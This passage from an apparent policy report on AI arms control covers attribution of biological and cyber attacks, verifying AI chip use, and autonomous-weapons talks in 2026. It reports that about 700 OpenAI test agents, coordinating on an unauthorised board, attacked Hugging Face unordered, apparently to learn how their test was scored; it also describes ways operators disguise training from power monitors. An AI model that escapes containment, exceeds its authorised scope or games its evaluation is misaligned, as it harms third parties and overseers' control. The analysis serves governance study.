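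Proof that AI contributed would therefore come mostly from a provider's records or the attacker's computer. Police can seize a computer from someone living in their own country, but foreign investigators cannot expect to obtain one from a government weapons laboratory. So AI's contribution is easiest to prove against people whom ordinary criminal law can already reach.

The commission returned to the subject in *Seeking the source* (Atlantic Council, 12 November 2026), which argues that AI could design agents that escape existing methods of attribution but could also improve those methods. Twenty-five years after the anthrax letters, the commission found the United States "still not fully ready" to determine who was responsible for a biological attack. Its director had earlier testified to Congress that the country lacked a plan and an apparatus for the task (George 2023, *Challenges and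 Opportunities to Investigating the Origins of Pandemics*).

### Investigators who need permission to enter

An investigation in another country depends on access as well as science. Since 1987, any UN member has been able to ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. This process, the Secretary-General's Mechanism, has no permanent inspectors and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance. The Secretary-General can start an investigation without a Security Council vote, so no permanent member can veto it.

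The investigators still need the consent of any country they want to enter. In 2013 a team waited nearly five months to enter Syria, and its mandate allowed it to report whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. The mechanism's field investigations have so far concerned chemical weapons, so nobody knows how well it would investigate an outbreak that was still spreading.

A country that has suffered an attack would usually let investigators in, because it wants the world to know about the attack. They could take samples from patients and trace the first cases. But the laboratory that made the weapon may be in another country, whose government has strong reasons to refuse them entry. The mechanism is therefore better suited to showing that an attack took place than to identifying the attacker.

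When the suspected laboratory and the victims are in the same country, that country's government can keep investigators away from both. Independent scientists could not study the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on site until 1992. They then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked directly downwind of a military plant. The evidence had survived for 13 years, but punishment is a remote threat when it could take that long to identify the culprit.

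Access also helps a country that is falsely accused. FAS's *We Need Biological Verification and Attribution Tools to Combat Disinformation* makes this argument about Russia's claims that the United States sponsored weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Investigators trusted by both sides could do more than a divided Security Council to clear an innocent government.

### An attack that nobody ordered

Investigators of a cyberattack have no germ or wreckage to examine, and an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, may attack without being told to. This happened in July 2026 to Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out, as it later described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical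 Report* (2026).

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated while it tested their hacking skills. METR, which investigated independently, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which no person had ordered. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

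OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began, which was much faster than the anthrax investigation. But the company was investigating its own system and accepted responsibility. A government that had planned the attack would have had no reason to do either.

A ban on malicious uses might not cover this incident, because there was no malicious user. A red line on AI behaviour, such as the IDAIS scientists' line on autonomous cyberattacks, would fit better. Governments could also penalise a developer for failing to contain its agents, which would require proof of carelessness but not of malice.

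The same accident could be far more dangerous between rival states. If agents escaped from a Chinese company's test and entered an American nuclear command network, or the reverse, the two governments might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, experts warn in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Nine days would be much too long. Melanie Sisson of Brookings points out that the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the intrusion was accidental or ordered.

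A truthful explanation might not help, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. To be believed, an innocent government would need evidence that a guilty one could not easily produce, such as the agents' full records. METR published its findings 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. An accused government would have to show such records to foreigners within hours, and the records might reveal how its most advanced systems worked.

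Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes a military hotline so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Washington and Beijing have since agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins doubts the value of the military hotline they already have. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She writes that Chinese officials will not talk until their leaders have decided on a response, which may take days.

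Sisson would also let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. If both governments kept this rule, an unexplained attack by software would more likely be an accident, but the rule would not help a government that suspected the other of breaking it.

International law also distinguishes accidents from attacks that a state ordered. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its own officials and of others who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It would usually not be responsible for the acts of AI agents that escaped from a private company. The state might still have failed in its duty to prevent harm to others from its territory, but that is less serious than an attack and would justify a smaller penalty.

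### What wreckage can show

The physical evidence left by drones and missiles usually reveals more about who made them than about who used them. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck two Saudi oil facilities, and the Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility. UN experts judged that the weapons could not have flown that far from Houthi territory, and the Secretary-General later reported that the cruise missiles were of Iranian origin. Iran denied carrying out the attack. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank within a week, before the UN reported its findings.

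Enforcing a ban on autonomous attacks would also require investigators to learn whether a person or the software chose the target. The best evidence would be the drone's memory, if it survived, and the operator's records. A commander whose drone hit a hospital could blame a malfunction or insist that an operator had chosen the target by mistake, and outsiders might have no way to check either story.

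One answer is to hold a state responsible for whatever its weapons hit, whether a person or software chose the target. That would give armies a reason to be careful and make violations easier for investigators to prove. But it would punish unlawful attacks of every kind, and would not enforce a ban on letting software choose targets.

### How much proof a penalty needs

Institutions use different standards of proof for punishing a state, and those that can impose the heaviest consequences usually require stronger proof.

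| Who decides | Standard | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal court | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Prison |
| The International Court of Justice, for the gravest charges | "Fully conclusive" evidence | A ruling that a state broke the law |
| OPCW investigators | Reasonable grounds to believe | A public finding, such as those that preceded the suspension of Syria's vote |
| A British minister imposing sanctions | Reasonable grounds to suspect | Frozen assets and a travel ban |

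The genetic link to the anthrax flask might have met the British standard for sanctions, but not the one for a criminal conviction. A protocol would have to specify which standard applied to each penalty. It would also have to specify whose evidence counts, because governments often base accusations on intelligence they won't publish. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Iraq had none, so other governments have since had good reason to ask for more than an assurance.

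False-flag attacks, in which the attacker tries to make someone else look guilty, are another reason for caution. If the Justice Department was right about Ivins, the anthrax letters were an example. The notes carried the date of the September 11 attacks and praised Allah. In October 2001, ABC News wrongly reported that the powder contained an additive associated with Iraq. The FBI eventually looked inside an American laboratory, but a government under pressure to retaliate quickly might have acted on the first explanation.

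Supporters of deterrence reply that attribution doesn't have to be perfect. An attacker can't be sure what mistakes he will make or who will betray him, and even a small chance of ruin may be enough to stop him. RAND expects the odds of getting caught to influence states and well-funded groups more than isolated individuals. With the figures from the third row of the earlier table, cutting the chance of correct attribution from 60% to 20% would raise the penalty needed to deter an attack from 500 to 1,500. A government that depends on foreign trade might have that much to lose.

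This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that other governments would impose the heaviest penalties on weak evidence. They probably wouldn't, just as Becker's juries hesitate to convict when a sentence seems excessive. The protocol could instead set a milder penalty for weaker evidence, which the model by Baliga and colleagues also allows. Suppose that investigators look into ten attacks, and become 60% sure of the culprit in four cases and 95% sure in two more. If the protocol imposed a fixed penalty of 100 whenever investigators were at least 60% sure, the real attackers would receive an average penalty of 43 per attack. If it imposed 300 but required 95% confidence, the average would be 57. If it imposed 100 on the weaker evidence and 300 on the stronger, the average would be 81.

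Punishing on the weaker evidence would also mean that, if the investigators' confidence was accurate, one or two of the six parties punished had probably done nothing. Penalties based on such evidence should therefore be reversible, such as a suspended vote or frozen assets. Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane, in an article that NTI reprinted, argue for combining better attribution with more transparency and clearer accountability. An accused government that had already opened its laboratories would be easier to clear.

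*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) relies less on identifying the attacker. Its strategy for the United States includes attribution, but the Belfer Center, which published it, describes deterrence by punishment and by denial as "increasingly insufficient". The strategy also calls for better disease detection, medical treatment and recovery, which lower an attacker's expected gain even if investigators never find him.

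## Whether the use of AI can be verified

Verification is meant to find a breach while someone is still preparing the weapon, whereas vaccines and medical care limit the harm after an attack. It raises d, the chance of detection, in the deterrence inequality, and it shortens the time a cheat can go unnoticed in the repeated game. How well it works depends on what the rule limits, because inspectors can check only what leaves evidence they can access.

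### What an inspector could see

Advanced AI chips leave many traces. A few factories make them, each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. An inspector could compare a manufacturer's sales with a buyer's stock, look for buildings with unusual power supplies, and use the number of chips to estimate how large a model they could train. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that businesses nearly always report chip purchases to the tax authorities, because they would otherwise lose large tax savings. By his estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be hard to disguise.

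An inspector enforcing a ban on uses of AI has less evidence. A provider's logs show what a customer asked but seldom why, and nobody keeps logs for an open-weight model on a private computer. An operator can declare what jobs its chips are running, but the same job may help develop a vaccine or a weapon, as may the same laboratory equipment. Weapons software can be changed after the inspectors leave. Informants and intelligence agencies can learn what someone intends, but a treaty cannot guarantee that there will be an informant.

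Most research on AI verification concerns AI systems and the chips they run on. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as independently confirming such things as how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. An inspector could confirm all of that without learning what any user wanted from the system.

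Two long surveys appeared in July 2025. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a RAND working paper, considered only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) assumed harder conditions, such as developers who can spread training across many small data centres. It concluded that nobody could yet verify rules on the work done in data centres, but that five years of serious effort would make this possible. It rated verification for AI-enabled weapons "very limited" at the time and only "limited" after five years.

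The table compares six methods.

| Method | What it can prove | What it exposes | Readiness | Can it reveal purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Where chips are and who owns them | The size and location of a country's computing power | Feasible for new chips, harder for those already sold | No |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether a site matches its declaration | The site's layout and equipment | Ready, but slow and labour-intensive | No |
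| Workload checks | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Patterns of activity, and sometimes models and data | Laboratory tests | Only if the rule concerns the type of work or data |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | That a chip ran only what its licence allowed | A record of the chip's activity | Current chips are probably not secure enough | No |
| Cryptographic proofs | That a stated computation produced a stated result | Very little, by design | Practical for small computations | No |
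| Protected whistleblowing | Whatever the staff know | Possibly trade or military secrets | Ready, but of uncertain effect | Yes |

### Finding the chips

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors track chips from manufacture to destruction by checking the location and owner of a random sample. A small sample can expose a large diversion but will probably miss a small one. If a country has registered a million chips and moved 10,000 to a hidden site, an inspector who asks to see 300 chips, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the country has moved only eight, the chance is about 0.2%.

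A register of chips would also show an enemy where to attack. Baker and colleagues respond that the United States and the Soviet Union disclosed the locations of their nuclear bases to each other despite the same risk.

Inspectors who visit a data centre can count its chips, install cameras and compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers such inspections feasible today. They can't provide continuous monitoring, though, and the paper cites experts who think the strictest audits, with short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample hardware, are not yet feasible. Neither kind of visit reveals much about how the chips are used, because a rack of chips looks and sounds the same whether it is being used to design a cancer drug or a toxin.

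### Checking what the chips compute

A rule might allow a data centre to run finished models (inference) but not to train new ones. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether an inspector could distinguish the two by measuring the electricity a chip draws. He clamped a sensor to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained his software only on permitted work, and it flagged anything that looked different.

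The system flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 bursts of training that he had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. Earlier systems learned from examples of forbidden training, and one detected only 43% of the training when an operator used a disguise that was not among its examples.

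The method is most vulnerable while the inspector is recording permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the software may accept training as normal. Adding 18 short stretches of training to 340 of permitted work made the software miss one kind of hidden training, with no sign of a problem. Kimpson also used only one chip and a small model, and did not test whether an operator could evade the software by adjusting the disguise.

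False alarms could be a problem in large data centres. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that rate held, a data centre with 100,000 monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for simultaneous alarms from thousands of chips, which a large training run would produce. They would not be able to distinguish training on a few chips from the false alarms.

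Another method monitors data traffic rather than electric current. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a timestamped hash of all data entering or leaving a data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and nobody can reconstruct the data from it. Inspectors could later ask the operator to show that its declared work accounts for all the traffic. The paper doesn't specify which work a treaty should allow, and the method can't detect chips at an undeclared site.

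Inspectors could also rerun randomly chosen parts of the declared work to see whether the results match. This would require access to the operator's models and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack works, says an ideal scheme would show that one side is following the rules while both sides keep their most important secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a secure computer centre where inspectors control the machines and the operator controls what information leaves it, so that little more than a pass or fail result gets out, and Harack and colleagues propose something similar. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

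Inspectors can use these checks to determine purpose only if drafters define it in measurable terms. Baker and colleagues give the example of training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. A list of sequences would work like the CWC's schedules of chemicals, which inspectors can apply without judging intent. But researchers may need some of the listed sequences to make a vaccine. If the protocol exempted that work, inspectors would have to judge purpose again. Without an exemption, it would ban a kind of research rather than only harmful uses.

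### Hardware that reports or refuses

Manufacturers could build verification into AI chips. In the design described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), each chip needs a valid licence to work. The chip generates a random number, an authority signs it with a secret digital key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key wired into its circuits. Because the number is different each time, an owner can't reuse an old licence. By the paper's estimate, the chance of a number repeating is about one in 10²⁵, even after a million chips have requested licences twice a day for five years.

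*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists other possible chip features. A chip could report its location. It could limit how fast it exchanges data with other chips, which would stop anyone from combining thousands of them to train a large model. It could also block a large training run from starting until every party to an agreement had approved it.

A chip that cannot run without a licence also enforces the rule, so the agreement relies less on governments that may be unwilling to punish violations. But whoever controls the licences could shut down part of another country's economy. Baker and colleagues would reduce this danger by requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

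Existing chips are probably not secure enough to verify how AI is used. Baker and colleagues report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the security features of Intel and AMD processors in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after making the chip. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

Secure chips could also sign certificates stating that a particular model produced a particular result from particular data, but an inspector would have to trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for this trust by showing mathematically that a computation was done correctly, without revealing the data or the model. Producing one takes far more computing power than the original computation, which makes the method impractical for the largest models. The proof also doesn't show the purpose of the computation,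 so a weapons team and a vaccine team that ran the same program on the same virus would obtain equally valid proofs.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) contains the idea that comes closest to policing use through hardware. It considers bans on deploying AI in certain ways, such as in nuclear weapons systems, and suggests licences that could detect unauthorised code as it runs, but leaves their design to future research.

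### People who know the purpose

Staff often know what a project is for, so whistleblowers can reveal its purpose when sensors can't. Under the programme Baker and colleagues describe, staff would meet inspectors regularly and in person, which would make it harder for an employer to silence them. They could report anonymously and receive a reward. Inspectors would keep their questions within agreed limits to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

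Whistleblowing works better against large projects. OpenAI credited 287 of its people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If everyone on a secret project independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94% with 287 people and 6% with six. A government can make reports less likely by selecting loyal staff and watching them closely, and AI may reduce the number of staff it needs.

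Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies, and governments would keep spying on one another. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services instead of finding them itself. Intelligence can also reveal a suspect's purpose without their cooperation.

### Three agreements that restrict chips

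The strictest compute-based proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. They want to prevent anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every mental task until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. They expect the treaty to reduce misuse as well, but that is not its main purpose.

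Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model. The coalition would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for training with between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require neither for anything smaller. Several existing models exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations to train. People could still use such models.

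Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips until tamper-resistant hardware was available. The coalition would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, then with stronger measures to disrupt the work.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Scher and colleagues regret having to restrict research, but think the alternative would eventually be to monitor ordinary home computers.

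Chips for Peace, O'Keefe's plan for regulating the most advanced models, is less restrictive. Governments would monitor the companies that use the most cloud computing. National law would still govern models without dangerous abilities, however many chips their developers had used. International experts and other members would assess whether each government was enforcing the standards. O'Keefe admits that this works best when private companies do most of the development and their governments regulate them in good faith.

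In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train advanced models and would instead make chips suited only to running existing ones. Owners would have to register their old chips, and governments would phase them out. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and one of the researchers, told Nautilus that the new chips could also be set to run only approved models. The plan assumes that the United States and China both want a pause, provided each can confirm that the other is keeping to it.

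Such chips already exist on a small scale. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes one from Taalas, a Toronto company, with an eight-billion-parameter Meta model permanently etched into its circuits. Taalas says the chip runs that model about 74 times as fast as an Nvidia H200, but nobody had published an independent test. The chip still accepts add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, so etching in an approved model may not keep its safeguards in place.

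### What these rules burden and what they miss

Critics object that chip controls hinder legitimate work and overlook small, dangerous models. Proposals for these controls partly support both objections. O'Keefe concedes that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, the material at the centre of nuclear controls, and that nobody knows whether governments can verify an agreement on chip controls at an acceptable cost.

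The draft treaty on superintelligence would place a heavy burden on some legitimate users. A pharmaceutical laboratory like the one described at the start, with 3,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second (a reasonable figure for an H100), would need approval for any training run longer than about two hours. A run longer than ten days would be illegal. Scher and colleagues promise exceptions for safe, specialised AI. But to grant one, officials would have to examine what the laboratory was doing, and a limit on computing power was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

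None of the three plans fully covers small models. Baker and colleagues leave small projects out of their survey, partly because checking them could mean intruding on people's own computers. In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday defend the hardwired pause but accept that inspectors may be unable to detect someone training a small model on a single computer. They argue that the pause is aimed at models more powerful than today's best, and that training those would take hundreds of thousands of chips.

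That is a fair defence of the pause, but it means the pause would do little about today's misuse. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once someone has trained a dangerous model, rules on training matter less and governments have to restrict its use. Scher and colleagues say restricting use would take more invasive measures than their own plan. Open-weight models already come close to the best closed ones, so a limit on training would come too late to remove the help they offer malicious users. It could still prevent the next model from offering more, which a ban on uses can't do.

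Checks on chips might help the companies that export controls now hurt. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how a buyer used the chips, it might not need to refuse sales to whole countries. Graylin and Triolo could welcome the extra trade, but they would have to accept foreign inspectors or sensors in the buyers' data centres. The sensors would be much better at detecting a large training run than a small weapons project.

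### Six people and eight rented chips

Suppose the six people from the opening example rent eight H100s for two weeks to train a small model that predicts which changes would make a virus more contagious. At $3 per chip-hour, this costs about $8,000. Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 times as many chip-hours to train Astra.

If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, the group uses about 4 × 10²¹ operations, less than half of what the draft treaty allows without approval. The group would need 36 days to reach the limit. If the data centre has sensors like Kimpson's, they may detect within seconds that the chips are training a model, but this training is legal. Under Chips for Peace, the group is much too small to appear among the largest users of cloud computing.

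The hardwired pause might stop the group, once cloud companies had replaced their old chips. But the group could buy a used graphics card instead. Kimpson used one chip to train a test model with 168 million parameters, nearly twice as many as AlphaFold has by Graylin's figures. The group might also find a suitable model that someone else had already published.

Under a ban on uses, the group may be breaking the law from the first day, but somebody has to discover this before the ban can be enforced. The cloud company knows the customer's name, how the customer paid and how long the chips ran. It doesn't normally look at customers' data. If the protocol required the company to ask what the model was for, the group could answer "vaccine research", and an inspector who opened the files would find virus sequences consistent with that answer. Better evidence would come from the group's private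 messages, a member who goes to the police, or an order for synthetic DNA.

Suppose the cloud company's records have a 1% chance of exposing the group, an informant 6% and screening of its DNA order 40%. If these chances are independent, the group has about a 7% chance of being detected before it orders DNA and a 44% chance once its order has been screened. With the figures from the third row of the earlier table, the penalty needed to deter it would be about 3,600 if the DNA company didn't screen orders, and 570 if it did. So most of the deterrence would come from DNA screening, which works the same way whether or not the group used AI.

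The ban on uses still has one advantage here. If the informant comes forward during the first week, the police can arrest the group for what it is doing with the model. Under the chip rules, the group's training run is legal, so the police would have to rely on some other law.

If a government trained a huge model in secret, a breach of the chip rules would be easier to detect than a breach of a ban on uses. The government would need thousands of chips, a large power supply and hundreds of staff, all of which inspectors or spies might find. Under a ban on uses, inspectors and spies would have no reason to look for these until they suspected the model's purpose, and a government running its own model has no outside provider to report it.

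### Proving that a person approved the attack

Monitoring chips does little to help regulate autonomous weapons, because the software that guides a drone can run on a cheap processor. Counting the weapons doesn't help much either. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range nuclear forces. Inspectors could check that a missile was gone. But a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could remove the approval step with a software update after the inspectors had left.

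Some proposals would therefore check each attack instead of each weapon. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep tamper-proof records showing that a person had controlled every attack. In a simple version, the control station saves the picture the operator saw, the operator's identity, the chosen target and the time of approval. It sends only a hash of this record to the treaty's inspectors, so they learn nothing about the operation. If another country later disputes the attack, the army hands over the record and the inspectors calculate the hash again, which won't match the original if even one pixel has changed.

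The hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the army sent it, but not that the record was true. Software could choose a target and then enter an approval in an officer's name. An army could also leave some attacks out of its records. To discourage this, a treaty could presume that any attack without a matching hash was autonomous unless the army proved otherwise. Investigators would still need to know whose drone it was, and an enemy could make a false accusation by producing wreckage from an attack that never happened.

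An accurate record would at least let inspectors measure exactly how long a person took to decide. An officer who approves 100 targets an hour spends an average of 36 seconds on each, and some Israeli officers who used Lavender reported spending less. The treaty would still have to define how much time and information meaningful control requires.

The control station's record stops when jamming cuts the link, and the explosion often destroys the drone's own record of what it did next. Drones could be designed to abandon an attack whenever they lose contact, and inspectors could test a few to confirm that they do. But the army would lose the software's main military benefit, and it could reverse the change in wartime.

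The records would also contain information armies prefer to keep secret, including how they find targets and which officer approved a strike that killed civilians. A government could agree to create the records and then refuse to let inspectors see them after a disputed attack. Inspectors could report the refusal itself as a breach only if governments had accepted that rule when they joined.

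## What states have agreed to and refused

Governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty limiting autonomous weapons. Their conduct there is evidence of what they want, but a refusal is stronger evidence than a promise. A government gives up almost nothing by making a promise that nobody can check. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the ban on biological weapons while expanding its own programme. A government that refuses a popular rule loses some goodwill, so it probably expects to use the freedom it is keeping.

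### The vote on autonomous weapons

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where all 193 UN members discuss disarmament, voted on a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* reports that 163 states voted for it. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia, abstained. The resolution is not binding, so the vote shows only that most governments want negotiations or want to appear to want them.

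The negotiations would take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2023 its parties asked a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for negotiating from this draft grew from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

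The experts eventually agreed on a text, but RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that US and Russian delegates had first spent about 15 hours changing it in September and removed an important safeguard, the requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before an attack. The requirement was not demanding. Israel's Lavender program would have met it on paper, because an officer approved every target, even if he spent only 20 seconds on it.

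This change helps explain why the two governments oppose a treaty. A government that wanted everyone to show restraint but feared others would cheat would normally ask for stricter checks. The United States and Russia weakened the rule instead, which suggests they want the weapons even if their rivals would give them up. They may also believe that no check could work, but that would not explain why they objected to the safeguard itself.

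The United States publicly argues that each state should impose its own controls in line with the existing laws of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a report by The Guardian. Those laws already require armies to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm. But they do not specify how much a person must know about a target before a machine attacks it, which a new treaty would have to settle.

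### How the Geneva conference ended

States brought very different timetables to the CCW's review conference, which opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to agree on a treaty within a year. An Irish-led group of 50 states had proposed 25 days of negotiations over three sessions in 2027. The United States had suggested spending five years on a non-binding document. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch replied that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

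The talks ended early on 21 November. The parties gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument (an agreed document of any kind) and to recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding agreement was "still open", A News reported. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

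Russia did most to weaken the mandate. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relaying The Guardian, quotes diplomats who accused the Russians of deliberately wasting time from the first day, while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. The diplomats were not neutral, because their governments were arguing with Russia. But Excélsior had already reported that Russia was using procedural objections before the meeting to stop the European Union from condemning the war in Ukraine at the conference. Procedural disputes also prevented the parties from reviewing how well they were carrying out the existing treaty.

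Other countries' positions are less clear. Antena 3 lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, but France and Germany were also among the 50 states that had called a month earlier for a strict mandate to negotiate a binding one. China abstained in October but told the conference it was willing to support a new protocol. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations considers this a calculated ambiguity, since China favours binding rules only "when conditions have matured". Because Russia and the United States are blocking a treaty, China could support one without expecting to be bound by it, so its support is weak evidence of what it would accept.

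The CCW decides by consensus, as does the BWC's working group. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a text, there would be only a 28% chance that none objected. In practice, drafters know who the likely objectors are and try to write texts they will accept. Under a two-thirds rule, the 163 governments that voted for negotiations in October would have defeated the five opponents.

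Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the CCW, without the states that oppose it, as other governments did with cluster bombs in 2008. The United States and Russia never joined the cluster bomb treaty. Russia has since used cluster bombs in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied them to Ukrainian forces. An autonomous weapons treaty made this way could have clearer rules and inspectors, and might embarrass states that ignored it, but it would not bind the states most likely to use the weapons. The CCW's consensus rule keeps those states in the talks, but it does so by letting them remove whatever they dislike.

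The experts must now reach consensus on the instrument's contents and legal status. Russia and the United States could therefore use the same veto in 2028, unless the war in Ukraine or experience of fighting against such weapons has changed their minds.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

While delegates argued in Geneva, the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and discussed human control of military AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings points out that each government thought this restraint wise whether or not the other accepted it, so the understanding was not a bargain. Such a promise needs no penalty, but it is little evidence of whether the two governments would give up something they wanted.

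The talks since May 2026 have covered more subjects, but the two governments have often described them differently.

| 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | A "protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| September, New York and Washington | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would begin in November, and a channel for incidents | A first dialogue already held, another due in November, and a channel for incidents |
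| November, Shenzhen | No major military operation without a person involved | Cooperation to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

Scott Bessent was the one who used the term "protocol" in May. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue, The Standard reported. In September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, Bessent said he hoped to discuss protocols for runaway AI agents and for hackers who do not work for any government, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. By late November neither government had published a protocol.

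The incident channel is more concrete, but its value depends on unsettled details. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer the call. Without an agreed definition, officials might hesitate to report an escaped AI agent for fear of admitting to an attack.

The Chinese and American governments disagreed about when their AI dialogue started. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry, which counted a discussion during September's trade talks as the first round. The American government described a November meeting as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dates that meeting to 27 November, and three days earlier Caixin's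 *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the meeting took place.

The Shenzhen understanding comes closest to a red line on use. Donald Trump and Xi met on 19 November, and Bessent described the result on American television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and then that "no major military operation" should start without a person. The second version is much weaker. If a general orders an offensive and 500 drones then select their own targets, the general has complied with the second version because a person was involved in launching the operation, but all 500 attacks would break the specimen clause on autonomous weapons.

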